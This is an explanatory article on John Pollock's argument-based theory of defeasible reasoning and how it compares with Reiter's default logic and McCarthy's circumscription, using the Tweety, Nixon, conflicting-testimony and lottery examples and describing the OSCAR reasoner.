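# John Pollock's critique of default logic and other nonmonotonic logics

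## Default logic, circumscription and reasoning by argument

John L. Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher of knowledge. In *How to Reason Defeasibly* (1992), he set out to build a general-purpose program that draws revisable conclusions. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he tried to handle some cases that all existing theories of such reasoning, including his own, tended to get wrong. Both papers appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *Justification and Defeat* also compares his theory with two developed by AI researchers, Raymond Reiter's default logic and John McCarthy's circumscription.

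All three theories deal with defeasible reasoning, in which a reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion even though the premises still stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the stock example. Birds usually fly, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they must withdraw that conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly. Deductive logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from any larger set that includes them. A logic in which an added premise can remove a conclusion is nonmonotonic.

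Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give two reasons why deduction cannot be preserved by writing the exceptions into a rule, such as "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, birds with broken wings and so on". First, nobody can complete the list. Second, even with a complete list, a reasoner would have to prove that Tweety is none of the exceptions before concluding that Tweety flies, when usually all it knows is that Tweety is a bird.

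### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a technical report that preceded the journal article of 1980, kept classical logic whole and added a new kind of rule to it. A default has the form

A : B / C

where A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. Given A, and provided that B is consistent with what the reasoner believes, the reasoner concludes C. (A default may have several justifications, and then each of them must pass the consistency test.) "Birds normally fly" becomes bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x). A default like this one, whose justification is the same as its conclusion, is a normal default.

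The hard part is the phrase "what the reasoner believes". It has to cover the conclusions of the other defaults as well as the known facts, and those conclusions depend in turn on the same consistency test. Reiter's way out of the circle was to guess a set of beliefs and check it. Let W be the known facts and D the defaults. Take any candidate set E and use it only for testing justifications. Then let Γ(E) be the smallest set that meets three conditions:

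1. it contains W;
2. it contains everything that follows from its own members by classical logic;
3. whenever it contains the prerequisite of a default in D, and E does not contain the negation of any of that default's justifications, it contains the default's conclusion.

E is an extension if Γ(E) = E, that is, if the facts and the permitted defaults yield exactly the set that the reasoner guessed. Brewka and colleagues show that it would not be enough to ask for a smallest set closed under logic and the defaults. Suppose there are no facts and the only default is "if a is consistent, conclude b". The set of consequences of not-a would then qualify, because the presence of not-a blocks the default, even though nothing supports not-a.

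The Tweety example has one extension, which contains the conclusion that Tweety flies. If we add to W the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, then W alone entails that Tweety does not fly. The default's justification fails, and in the only remaining extension Tweety does not fly.

The other standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, which gives two normal defaults:

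- Quaker(Nixon) : pacifist(Nixon) / pacifist(Nixon)
- Republican(Nixon) : ¬pacifist(Nixon) / ¬pacifist(Nixon)

Reiter proved that every extension consists of the logical consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the defaults. A theory with two defaults therefore has four candidates to check.

| Candidate: the two facts plus | Defaults that pass the test | What the facts and those defaults give | Extension? |
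|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | a contradiction | no |
| pacifist | the Quaker default | pacifist | yes |
| not pacifist | the Republican default | not pacifist | yes |
| both conclusions | neither | the two facts only | no |

So there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Brewka and colleagues run the same computation on a professor who is also a department chair, where professors normally teach and department chairs normally do not.

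When a default theory has two extensions, a credulous reasoner picks one of them. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Pollock noted that the standard formulation of default logic is credulous, and for his comparison he used a skeptical variant in which a conclusion must hold in every minimal extension. "Minimal" is redundant here, because no extension of a default theory can properly contain another.

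Some default theories have no extension. One example is a theory with no facts and the single default "if not-a is consistent, conclude a". If a candidate extension does not contain a, the default applies and adds a. If it does contain a, the default is blocked and nothing else supports a. Neither candidate is therefore an extension. A theory whose defaults are all normal always has at least one extension.

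### Circumscription

McCarthy's circumscription uses ordinary logical sentences and adds no new rules of inference, but it changes which models of those sentences count. A model is a way things could be that makes all the sentences true. In classical logic, a conclusion follows if it holds in every model. In circumscription, it follows if it holds in every model where some chosen property applies to as few things as possible. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription*, which introduced the method, describes it as a formal version of people's common tendency to assume that the objects they can show to have a property are the only ones that have it.

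Circumscription handles default rules by minimizing abnormality. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy wrote "birds normally fly" as "every bird that is not abnormal in a certain aspect flies". Each default rule gets its own aspect, because everything is abnormal in some way, and a bird that cannot fly may still have normal feathers.

In the notation of Brewka and colleagues, let A(ab, Z) be the conjunction of all the axioms, where ab is the abnormality predicate and Z stands for the predicates that may change while ab shrinks. The circumscription of ab is the sentence

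A(ab, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < ab]

where p < ab means that everything with property p is abnormal but not the other way round. In words: the axioms hold, and no smaller set of abnormal things would satisfy them, even with the predicates in Z adjusted to fit. The adjustment is essential. If the facts about who flies were fixed in advance, making fewer birds abnormal could never lead to the conclusion that a bird flies.

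Nixon needs two axioms besides the two facts about him:

- Quaker(x) ∧ ¬ab₁(x) ⊃ pacifist(x)
- Republican(x) ∧ ¬ab₂(x) ⊃ ¬pacifist(x)

Circumscription here minimizes ab₁ and ab₂ together, lets "pacifist" vary, and holds "Quaker" and "Republican" fixed. If Nixon is a pacifist, he must be an abnormal Republican, and he may or may not be an abnormal Quaker as well. If he is not a pacifist, he must be an abnormal Quaker, and he may or may not be an abnormal Republican. That makes four models, as far as Nixon is concerned. The two in which he is abnormal in both ways are not minimal, because for each there is another model with one abnormality fewer. In one of the remaining models he is a pacifist and abnormal only as a Republican, and in the other he is not a pacifist and is abnormal only as a Quaker. Neither set of abnormalities includes the other, so both models are minimal. It follows that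 Nixon is abnormal in exactly one of the two ways, but it does not follow that he is a pacifist or that he isn't, since he is a pacifist in only one of the minimal models. Skeptical default logic gives the same result.

McCarthy's bird axioms contain the same kind of tie. Things do not fly unless they are abnormal in one aspect, and birds fly unless they are abnormal in a second. He observed that from these axioms alone one could infer only that a bird is abnormal in one aspect or the other. He broke the tie by hand, adding a "cancellation of inheritance" axiom that birds are abnormal in the first aspect, which blocks the general rule for birds. He added a similar axiom for penguins to block the rule that birds fly. An axiom that Republicans are abnormal as Quakers would also settle Nixon's case, but nothing in the example supports it over the opposite axiom, that Quakers are abnormal as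 Republicans.

### Pollock's theory of arguments

Pollock's account starts with how a reasoner builds arguments, in which every step rests on a reason. Some reasons are conclusive, meaning that their premises logically entail the conclusion. The rest are prima facie reasons, which create a presumption for the conclusion, though other considerations can overturn that presumption. For example, an object's looking red is a prima facie reason for believing that it is red. Likewise, the facts that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird together give a prima facie reason for believing that Tweety flies.

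Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, his term for whatever overturns a prima facie reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. If a trustworthy person who has examined the red-looking object reports that it is white, that report is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that the premises would not be true unless the conclusion were. Pollock abbreviated the undercutting claim as P ⊗ Q, where P is the premise and Q the conclusion. Suppose the observer learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. It would be unreasonable to keep inferring that the object is red, because the lighting undermines the connection between the look and the color. But the lighting is no reason to think that the object is some other color, since red things also look red under red light. Only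 prima facie steps can be defeated, because nobody can rationally accept the premises of a conclusive step and reject what they entail.

Pollock represented many arguments together in an inference graph. Each node is a step of reasoning, inference links run from a step to what follows from it, and defeat links run from a step to whatever it defeats. If two arguments reach the same conclusion, each gets its own node, since a consideration that defeats one may not defeat the other. In simple graphs, a step is defeated if it rests on a defeated step or if an undefeated step defeats it. Otherwise it is undefeated.

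Prakken and Horty apply such a graph to Tweety in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. Tweety looks like a penguin, which is a prima facie reason to think that he is one, and being a penguin is a conclusive reason to think that he is a bird. Nine out of ten observed birds fly, which is a reason to believe that most birds fly, and so that Tweety can fly. But an ornithologist reports that most penguins cannot fly, which is a reason to believe that Tweety cannot. These two conclusions rebut each other. A third argument undercuts the step from "most birds fly" to "Tweety can fly". Penguins are a subclass of birds, and most of them do not fly, so the figure for birds in general is no guide to whether Tweety can. Nothing in the graph defeats this third argument, so the argument that Tweety can fly is defeated, and the argument that he cannot stands because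 it has lost its only defeater. Nixon's graph contains two rebutting arguments and no undercutter. Under Pollock's principle of collective defeat, equally good opposing arguments defeat one another, so the reasoner forms no belief about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

Pollock himself pointed out how closely his reasons match the devices of the other two systems. In default logic, a prima facie reason corresponds to a default whose justifications are the negations of its defeaters. In circumscription it corresponds to an axiom with an abnormality clause, plus one further axiom for each defeater. The red object then looks like this:

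- **Default logic:** looks-red : ¬red-light / red
- **Circumscription:** looks-red ∧ ¬ab ⊃ red, and red-light ⊃ ab, with ab minimized

The default here has to be non-normal. The normal version, looks-red : red / red, would still yield "red" after someone had noticed the lamp, because an object under a red lamp may well be red. In default logic, then, a justification that differs from the conclusion can function as an undercutting defeater. The same device works for Tweety. If "no penguin flies" is weakened to "penguins normally do not fly", the two normal defaults give two extensions, as in the Nixon case. Adding "not a penguin" to the justifications of the bird default leaves only the extension in which Tweety does not fly.

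### Justified and warranted belief

A graph records the reasoning done so far, and there is always more to do. Pollock therefore distinguished justified conclusions from warranted ones in *Defeasible Reasoning*. A conclusion is justified if it is undefeated in the graph of all the reasoning the reasoner has carried out. It is warranted if it would be undefeated in an ideal graph containing all possible reasoning from the same starting information. Suppose a reasoner accepts a claim on a prima facie reason, but its starting information also entails the opposite by a long proof it has not yet found. The belief is justified until the reasoner finds the proof, but it is never warranted.

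Defeasibility thus comes in two forms. Pollock called it synchronic when new information overturns a conclusion, as with Tweety, and diachronic when further reasoning about old information does. His 1994 paper deals only with justification, meaning what a reasoner should believe at a given stage of reasoning. Extensions and minimal models have no such stages. An extension includes every logical consequence of its members, however long the proof, and in this respect it is closer to warrant.

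### How the theories came about

The word "defeasible" entered philosophy from law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that some conditions can defeat a claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract is met. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to perception in 1957, with an early form of the red-light case. Pollock wrote in *Epistemology* that he first addressed the subject in an appendix to his 1965 dissertation, and that his first paper on it dates from 1967. He introduced the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeat in 1970.

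AI researchers came to the subject because they wanted programs that could plan, and most of them didn't know the philosophical literature. Planning requires assuming that an action leaves most things unchanged. Walking across a room, for example, does not move the light switch. Writing an axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged proved unworkable. Reiter, McCarthy, and the team of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle all published nonmonotonic systems in 1980.

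Pollock had a formal theory of his own by then, which he usually dated to 1979 and once to 1978. He left it unpublished because, he later said, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested." He published it in a book in 1986 and a paper in 1987, by which time he had also begun work on OSCAR, the program in which he tested his theories. Prakken and Horty judge that if he had published at once, his theory would have been the first argument-based theory of defeasible reasoning and one of the first nonmonotonic systems of any kind. By the time he did publish, AI researchers had their own nonmonotonic systems, and a few had independently started to work with arguments.

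Prakken and Horty credit Pollock with making undercutting defeat important in AI. A similar idea had appeared in AI in 1979, in the "uncancel" links of Scott Fahlman's semantic networks, but the people who later formalized those networks left it out for simplicity.

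## What default rules express and what a reasoner can compute

In *How to Reason Defeasibly*, Pollock found his theory close to default logic "in spirit" but saw profound differences. One is in what each system's rules stand for. Another disagreement, over what anyone can expect of a program that reasons defeasibly, arose from the paper's main task, building OSCAR.

### Learned generalizations and built-in reasons

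In Reiter's logic, "birds normally fly" is usually expressed as a rule of inference, and knowing that rule requires having learned something about birds. In a 1992 passage quoted by Prakken and Horty, Pollock contrasted such defaults, which "often represent contingent generalizations", with his own prima facie reasons, which he took to be logical relationships between concepts. On his view, it is a necessary feature of the concept red that an object's looking red gives the observer a prima facie reason to think it is red.

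Pollock argues for the contrast with a regress. If people had to learn from experience that red-looking things are usually red, they would have to collect cases and establish in each one that the object both looked red and was red. To establish that it was red, they would have to look at the object, or at something else such as a color chart or an instrument, and take what they saw to be as it looked. That step already uses the rule they are trying to learn, or another rule of the same kind that they would have had to learn earlier in the same way. The learning could never start, so at least one rule that leads from how things look to how they are must come before any induction.

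Pollock gave a parallel argument about time in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone who reads one clock tower and then turns to compare it with another assumes that the first has not jumped in the meantime. To learn by induction that things tend to keep their properties, people would have to observe the same object at different times, and they recognize an object as the same partly by its properties. If a chair and a desk exchanged shapes, colors and locations while nobody was looking, an observer would take each for the other. Recognizing objects therefore presupposes the stability that the induction was supposed to establish. Pollock allowed that induction can refine the assumption of stability, but not that it could be its source.

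Both arguments establish that a reasoner must start with some rules it has not learned, but a further argument is needed to show that those rules belong to the concepts. Evolution or a programmer could have supplied rules that merely happen to work well in the reasoner's surroundings. Pollock's later wording in *OSCAR*, an overview of the program, fits this weaker reading. He wrote that evolution or a designer gives intelligent agents their first inference schemes, which usually lead to true conclusions in the agents' normal surroundings, and that an agent "cannot learn anything about probabilities without them". Whether a scheme is reliable in given circumstances is a contingent matter.

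Learned generalizations still have to enter the reasoning somehow. Pollock's means for this is the statistical syllogism:

*Most A's are B's, and c is an A* is a prima facie reason for believing *c is a B*.

Here "most birds fly" is a premise, and the only rule is the general one. OSCAR can infer from a sample that most birds fly, and from this that Tweety flies. If it then learns that the sample was unrepresentative, it loses its support for the generalization and therefore for the conclusion about Tweety. In the usual default-logic version, the reasoner cannot doubt the generalization in this way, because a default is a rule and not a sentence, so no argument can support or count against it.

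The statistical syllogism must itself be one of the built-in rules, because without it a reasoner that knew most A's are B's could infer nothing about the next A. The rule also applies widely. For example, Prakken and Horty suggest that Pollock would have treated trust in an ornithologist's report as an application of it, with "most experts speak the truth about their field of expertise" as the generalization.

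A problem in Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* (2000) illustrates how such general rules work together. An object called Fred looks red to an observer. Merrill later tells the observer that the observer is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and after that Fred looks blue. The observer knows all along that, for someone wearing such glasses, a thing's looking blue does not make it highly probable that it is blue. OSCAR's rule for perception gives a reason to believe that Fred was red at first and another to believe that Fred is blue now. Its rule for persistence gives a reason to believe that Fred is still red, which conflicts with the belief that Fred is blue. But OSCAR also has an undercutting defeater for perception, which applies when looks are not a reliable guide in the present circumstances. The glasses meet that condition, so the inference that Fred is blue is defeated and OSCAR concludes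 that Fred is still red. The rules don't mention glasses or colors, because all the details of the case enter as premises.

### Writing Pollock's reasons as defaults

Two years later, Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* supplied material for a reply. It gave the translations described earlier, which turn a prima facie reason and its defeaters into a default or into circumscription axioms. Pollock presented them as a close parallel, not as a proof that the systems always agree. Still, a default's premise and conclusion can be any sentences, including "it looks red" and "it is red", and Reiter's definitions do not require a default to record a fact about things such as birds.

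Default logic can accommodate the statistical syllogism too. One way is to treat kinds as objects. Let Most(x, y) mean that most x's are y's, let In(z, x) mean that z is an x, and let Cut(x, y, z) mean that the figure for x's is no guide to whether z is a y. A single default then does the work:

Most(x, y) ∧ In(z, x) : In(z, y), ¬Cut(x, y, z) / In(z, y)

Pollock's defeater for subclasses can be written as an ordinary sentence: if z also belongs to a subclass of the x's, and most members of that subclass are not y's, then Cut(x, y, z). Suppose that most birds are fliers, that penguins are a subclass of birds, that most penguins are non-fliers and that Tweety is a penguin. These facts entail Cut(birds, fliers, Tweety), which blocks the inference from Tweety's being a bird to its being a flier. The inference from its being a penguin is not blocked, so Tweety is a non-flier in the only extension.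 Because "Most birds fly" is now a sentence, the reasoner can infer it from observations by another default and give it up if the observations prove misleading.

John Horty built undercutting into default logic more directly in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He names each default and adds a predicate, Out, for those names. The reasoner stops considering a default d when their facts and conclusions entail Out(d). In the example of the red object, d₁ lets the reasoner infer "red" from "looks red", and d₂ lets them infer Out(d₁) from "a red light is shining on it". Because d₂ is also a default, a third rule can remove it, for example if the lamp is too weak to affect how anything looks. Then d₁ applies again. Nobody has to write a complete list of defeaters into d₁ beforehand. Prakken and Horty relate undercutting defeaters to what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons,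 and they note that Raz cited Pollock in 1975.

The objection is therefore more about how people used default logic than about the logic itself. Those who wrote "birds fly" as a default could have represented it differently in the same logic. The objection has some force as a criticism of that practice. Prakken and Horty confirm that AI has a tradition of putting facts about a particular domain into defeasible rules, and they credit Pollock as the first in AI to regard defeasible reasons as general principles of reasoning. The shortcut does little harm in a program with one narrow task, since the designer can study the birds beforehand and write down the result, but it doesn't help an agent that has to find out about birds for itself.

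Pollock later made a stronger charge in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calling the AI theories "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve" and arguing that they could not accommodate the kinds of defeasible reasoning people actually use. The translations count against that charge for perception and the statistical syllogism.

### Why no program can list the warranted conclusions

A good theorem prover produces all the sentences that follow from its premises and no others. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and relations, a program can meet this standard. The theorems of first-order logic are recursively enumerable, which means that an algorithm can generate them one after another, reaching each of them sooner or later and never producing anything else. The natural counterpart for a defeasible reasoner would be a program that generates all the warranted conclusions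 and no others. Pollock explained in *Defeasible Reasoning* why no such program can exist for a first-order language:

1. Suppose that a reasoner infers P from a prima facie reason. P is warranted only if ¬P is not a theorem, because a proof of ¬P would defeat the inference.
2. To make sure that P is warranted, the reasoner would therefore have to confirm that ¬P is not a theorem.
3. No algorithm can list the non-theorems. If one could, anybody could decide whether a sentence is a theorem by running the list of theorems and the list of non-theorems side by side and waiting for the sentence to turn up. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides this question for every sentence.
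4. A reasoner that waits for certainty will therefore never affirm some of its warranted conclusions. A reasoner that does not wait will sometimes affirm conclusions that are not warranted.

The same limit applies to default logic. A default theory with no facts and the single default "if P is consistent, conclude P" has only one extension, which contains P exactly when ¬P is not a theorem. If a program could list the consequences of any default theory, one could list the non-theorems by running it on this theory for every sentence P, a few steps at a time.

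In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the OSCAR manual, Pollock credits Reiter and David Israel with observing the problem informally in 1980, and describes his own contribution of 1992 as a more formal proof. He objects to how the builders of reasoning programs responded. They kept the theorem prover's standard and restricted themselves to less expressive languages, in which an algorithm can decide what follows from what. Pollock wrote that all automated defeasible reasoners except OSCAR "are crippled by this problem". Most of them were limited to propositional logic, which cannot express "all" or "some", or to even less expressive languages.

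### Conclusions that OSCAR can take back

OSCAR keeps the expressive language but does not require a conclusion to be final before accepting it. It accepts a conclusion as soon as it has an undefeated argument for it, retracts the conclusion if it later finds a defeater, and reinstates it if something defeats the defeater. Given a prima facie reason for P, OSCAR can accept P at once, search for a proof of ¬P, and withdraw P if it finds one. If no proof exists and nothing else counts against P, OSCAR is right to accept P from the start, although it may never determine that no proof exists.

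A reasoner of this kind needs a different measure of success, and Pollock introduced one under the name i.d.e.-adequacy. As *The Theoretical Basis* defines it, a reasoner is i.d.e.-adequate if, for every proposition in which it is interested:

- if the proposition is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage at which the proposition is justified and stays justified;
- if the proposition is unwarranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage at which it is unjustified and stays unjustified.

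"Interested" has a technical meaning here. OSCAR reasons backwards from the questions it has to answer as well as forwards from its premises, so it can ignore most of what follows from its beliefs, such as the infinitely many sentences of the form "P or Q" that follow from P.

An i.d.e.-adequate reasoner eventually settles on the right answer to every such question, but it doesn't signal when an answer is final. Logicians call a set Δ₂ if a program can approximate it in this way, changing its verdict on each item only finitely many times. Pollock noted that a reasoner can be i.d.e.-adequate if its warranted conclusions form a Δ₂ set, and that they do if its rules are "well behaved".

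Any proof of i.d.e.-adequacy has to rule out reasons that generate an endless chain of defeaters. Suppose argument 0 supports P, argument 1 defeats argument 0, argument 2 defeats argument 1, and so on, and the reasoner finds the arguments in that order. The latest argument found is always undefeated, so argument 0 is undefeated when the latest is even-numbered and defeated when it is odd-numbered. The reasoner therefore alternates forever between accepting P and withdrawing it. In the complete chain, nothing favors the even-numbered arguments over the odd-numbered ones, so P is not warranted, but the reasoner never settles on that answer.

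The abstract of *How to Reason Defeasibly* describes the reasoner as provably i.d.e.-adequate "subject to certain realistic assumptions". According to *The Theoretical Basis*, these concern the structure of the prima facie reasons and the adequacy of the part of the program that constructs arguments. Both are necessary. For example, a program that never found an existing proof of ¬P could go on believing P forever.

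The criterion also shaped the program's design. Reiter put the consistency test inside the rule, and in a first-order language no algorithm can always carry out that test. OSCAR instead draws a conclusion, recomputes which conclusions are defeated in a separate step, and repeats the cycle. It flags the conclusions it currently counts as defeated but has to keep reasoning from them. Pollock gives the example of two long arguments in which the final step of each defeats an early step of the other. If a reasoner completed one argument and then stopped developing the other, it would never discover that they defeat each other.

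Pollock could not use an existing theorem prover for the deductive part, because the standard ones prove a sentence by deriving a contradiction from its denial. When an argument contains defeasible steps, a contradiction may show only that one of those steps has failed. In 2000 Pollock reported a comparison between OSCAR, his own deductive reasoner, and OTTER, a respected theorem prover of the time, on 163 problems that Geoff Sutcliffe had chosen from a standard library. OSCAR failed on 3 of them and OTTER on 16. On the problems that both solved, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster. The comparison tested only deduction, not how soon OSCAR's defeasible conclusions become stable.

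I.d.e.-adequacy does not settle that either, because it sets no deadline. A reasoner could meet the criterion and still be wrong about a particular question for any length of time. Pollock accepted this, arguing that an agent has to act before its reasoning is complete and cannot avoid every mistake caused by too little time to think, just as it cannot avoid every mistake caused by too little information.

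### Restricting the language on purpose

Builders of other systems can reply that a restricted language is a price they chose to pay. Answer set programming, which grew out of work that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1988, is a good example. Its rules are close relatives of Reiter's defaults. The rule

red(X) :- looks_red(X), not red_light(X)

means that X is red if X looks red and the program cannot derive that X is under a red light. It corresponds to the default looks_red(x) : ¬red_light(x) / red(x). A solver such as clingo, developed at the University of Potsdam, replaces the variables with the names of the objects in the problem and then searches for answer sets, the counterparts of extensions. In the basic language, with finitely many objects, the search always ends, and the user gets a final answer of a kind that OSCAR cannot promise.

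In return, someone has to supply a list of the objects. This is easy for a timetable, where the teachers and rooms are given as part of the problem, but it is a serious limitation for an agent that keeps meeting things nobody has listed. Pollock similarly objected that a planning program that assumes complete information would need all the relevant facts about every kitten in the world to help someone adopt one.

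Pollock argues for the opposite choice from the premise that an agent with human-level intelligence must represent its beliefs in at least a first-order language. Such an agent needs first-order reasoning, so it never finishes constructing arguments, and no algorithm can always determine whether an argument for a given conclusion exists. Its reasoning must therefore be what Pollock called "doubly defeasible", meaning that the agent may have to revise its conclusions when it gets new information or when it thinks further about old information.

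Pollock's argument depends most on its starting premise, which he supported by claiming that "only very weak and inexpressive languages are decidable". That claim makes the choice look starker than it is. Description logics, which underlie some large medical vocabularies, can express many statements with "all" and "some", and algorithms can still decide what follows from them.

A program using a decidable language can always reach an answer, but not always quickly. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that even in propositional default logic, deciding whether a conclusion holds in every extension is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and search problems that known algorithms can take impractically long to solve. Even in a restricted language, a program may therefore have to act before it has its answer, in which case it too needs a policy for provisional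 belief.

Pollock's own policy did not catch on. He wrote that, to his knowledge, OSCAR was the only implemented reasoner that was doubly defeasible, and so the only one that could use full first-order logic. The OSCAR Project last updated the program's code in August 2005. Prakken and Horty list his work on resource-bounded reasoning (reasoning with limited time and computing power) among the parts of his work that have not survived.

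## Test cases: conflicting testimony, lotteries and self-defeating arguments

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock tested the theories on small examples where he thought it was fairly clear what a person ought to believe. None of the theories, including his own earlier one, gave the right answer in every example.

### Smith and Jones disagree about the weather

Smith and Jones are equally reliable. Smith says that it is raining outside, and Jones says that it is a fine sunny day. A listener with no other evidence should believe neither of them, in Pollock's view. If the listener admitted to having no better reason to believe in rain than in sunshine, and chose to believe in rain anyway, nobody would think this rational. Pollock concluded that "credulous reasoners are just wrong". (The terms "credulous" and "skeptical" come from a 1987 paper by Touretzky, Horty and Thomason.)

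Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason had defended credulous reasoning to Pollock in conversation, arguing that an agent with decisions to make does better to do something than nothing. Doyle (1982) had already studied how AI programs jump to conclusions "when actions demand decisions but solid knowledge fails". In Doyle's example, two picnic sites look equally good, so it makes sense to pick one at random. Pollock agreed, but he countered with a medical diagnosis in which the evidence for two diseases is tied. If neither disease is serious when left alone, but treatment for the wrong one would make the patient much worse, it is best to do nothing. A reasoner that had settled the tie at random before deciding what to do could not tell this case from the picnic, because its beliefs would no longer include the tie. Pollock therefore wanted a reasoner to preserve ties when deciding what to believe,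 and to break them, where sensible, when deciding what to do.

This is a good argument against believing whatever a randomly chosen extension contains, but extensions have other uses. Brewka and colleagues point out that in diagnosis and planning, people often want the extensions themselves, since each is a possible solution. A program that returns two extensions, one for each disease, preserves the tie. In any case, under skeptical default logic, the version Pollock used for his comparison, the listener believes neither Smith nor Jones. Circumscription gives the same result.

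Pollock's own theory needed more than the simple rule for inference graphs described earlier. By that rule, Smith's argument is defeated if Jones's is undefeated, and the reverse, so the rule assigns neither of them a status. His earlier theory therefore distinguished outright from provisional defeat:

1. A step is undefeated if nothing defeats it or any step behind it.
2. A step is also undefeated if the steps it directly rests on are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated outright.
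3. A step is defeated outright if it directly rests on a step that is defeated outright, or if an undefeated step defeats it.
4. Any other step is provisionally defeated.

A reasoner should not believe the conclusion of a defeated step, whether it is defeated outright or provisionally. But a provisionally defeated step, unlike one defeated outright, can still provisionally defeat other steps. Pollock called such steps "infectious". Suppose a fixture list gives the listener a reason to expect a cricket match this afternoon, and rain would be a reason to expect no match. Smith's report of rain then puts the match in doubt, even though the listener does not believe the report.

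### Conclusions that both sides support

Sometimes two conflicting arguments lead to the same result. In an example from the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, Nixon was presumably a dove because he was a Quaker, and presumably a hawk because he was a Republican. He cannot have been both, but hawks and doves are both politically extreme about the use of military force. In skeptical default logic, it follows that Nixon was politically extreme, because he is extreme in both extensions. Circumscription gives the same result, because he is extreme in every minimal model.

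David Makinson and Karl Schlechta named such results floating conclusions in 1991 and argued that a reasoner should accept them. Pollock's 1994 paper does not discuss them, but its inference graphs give the opposite result. Each argument has its own node for "Nixon was politically extreme", and each node depends on a provisionally defeated step. Neither node is undefeated, so the reasoner does not accept the conclusion.

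Horty's *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (2002) questioned whether reasoners should always accept floating conclusions. In its main example, the narrator's parents are about to die, and each has half a million dollars. The narrator wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but will lose the deposit unless at least half a million arrives within six weeks. A very reliable brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother, but their mother is leaving hers to the narrator. An equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister, but their father is leaving his to the narrator. Each letter implies that the narrator will get half a million dollars. But the letters contradict each other, and if each sibling is right only about their own inheritance, the narrator gets nothing.

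Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, replied that such examples contain hidden assumptions, in this case that witnesses who contradict each other lose credibility. If this assumption is made an explicit default, it undercuts both letters, and no floating conclusion remains.

Prakken later took a more qualified position. In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) sorted ten examples by intuition, after informally asking other people, mostly academics. They accepted the floating conclusion in four and rejected it in six. In one pair of examples, Anna says that a cup is red and Ben says that it is yellow. Both reports imply that the cup is a primary color and that its color has a longer wavelength than blue. The second conclusion is safer, because it would still be true if the cup were orange. Schuster and colleagues propose accepting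 floating conclusions unless a compromise between the two sides would make the conclusion false, or the conflict discredits the sources altogether. They reject Ginsberg's conclusion about Nixon because his Quaker and Republican sides may have balanced out.

If this sorting is right, neither automatic policy is adequate. Users of skeptical default logic have to add an undercutting default when the conclusion is unwarranted, and users of Pollock's theory have to add a direct reason when it is warranted, for example that most cups reported as both red and yellow are some color between the two.

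### A contradiction and an unrelated claim

Suppose that the listener also has a railway timetable, which is a prima facie reason to believe that a train leaves at nine. The disagreement about the weather should have no effect on this belief. But classical logic allows the listener to derive anything from a contradiction:

1. It is raining (from Smith).
2. Therefore, it is raining or no train leaves at nine.
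3. It is not raining (from Jones).
4. Therefore, no train leaves at nine.

Steps 1 and 3 are provisionally defeated, so under the earlier rule steps 2 and 4 are too. Step 4 can still affect other steps, and it rebuts the conclusion drawn from the timetable, so that conclusion also becomes provisionally defeated. The choice of the train was arbitrary, so a single disagreement between two witnesses would put every defeasible conclusion in doubt.

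Default logic and circumscription avoid this. In default logic, one extension contains "it is raining" and the other contains "it is not raining", but neither contains both. Both extensions therefore contain the conclusion about the train, and neither contains its denial. In every minimal model of circumscription, one witness's report is abnormal and the timetable is not.

In *Self-Defeating Arguments* (1991), Pollock traced the problem to the argument against the train, which contains two steps that defeat each other. He called a step self-defeating if the step, or anything it rests on, defeats another member of that group. He then added a clause that makes every self-defeating step defeated outright. Step 4 can then no longer affect other steps, and the listener can believe in the train again. Pollock first noticed self-defeating arguments in 1987 and thought they were a technical curiosity.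 By 1991 he thought they would "cripple defeasible reasoning" if a theory had no way to deal with them.

### Whether a lottery ticket will lose

A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, the statistical syllogism gives a prima facie reason to believe that it will lose, but the tickets cannot all lose. Henry Kyburg introduced this lottery paradox in 1961.

Pollock treated the lottery paradox as a case of collective defeat. If 999,999 of a million tickets lose, the remaining one must win, so the arguments that the other tickets will lose together rebut the argument that any given ticket will lose. A ticket holder should believe only that the ticket is very unlikely to win. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 2013) explains that default logic gives a million extensions, each with a different winner. No ticket loses in all of them, so a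 skeptical reasoner does not conclude that any particular ticket will lose. Circumscription gives the same result, with a million minimal models.

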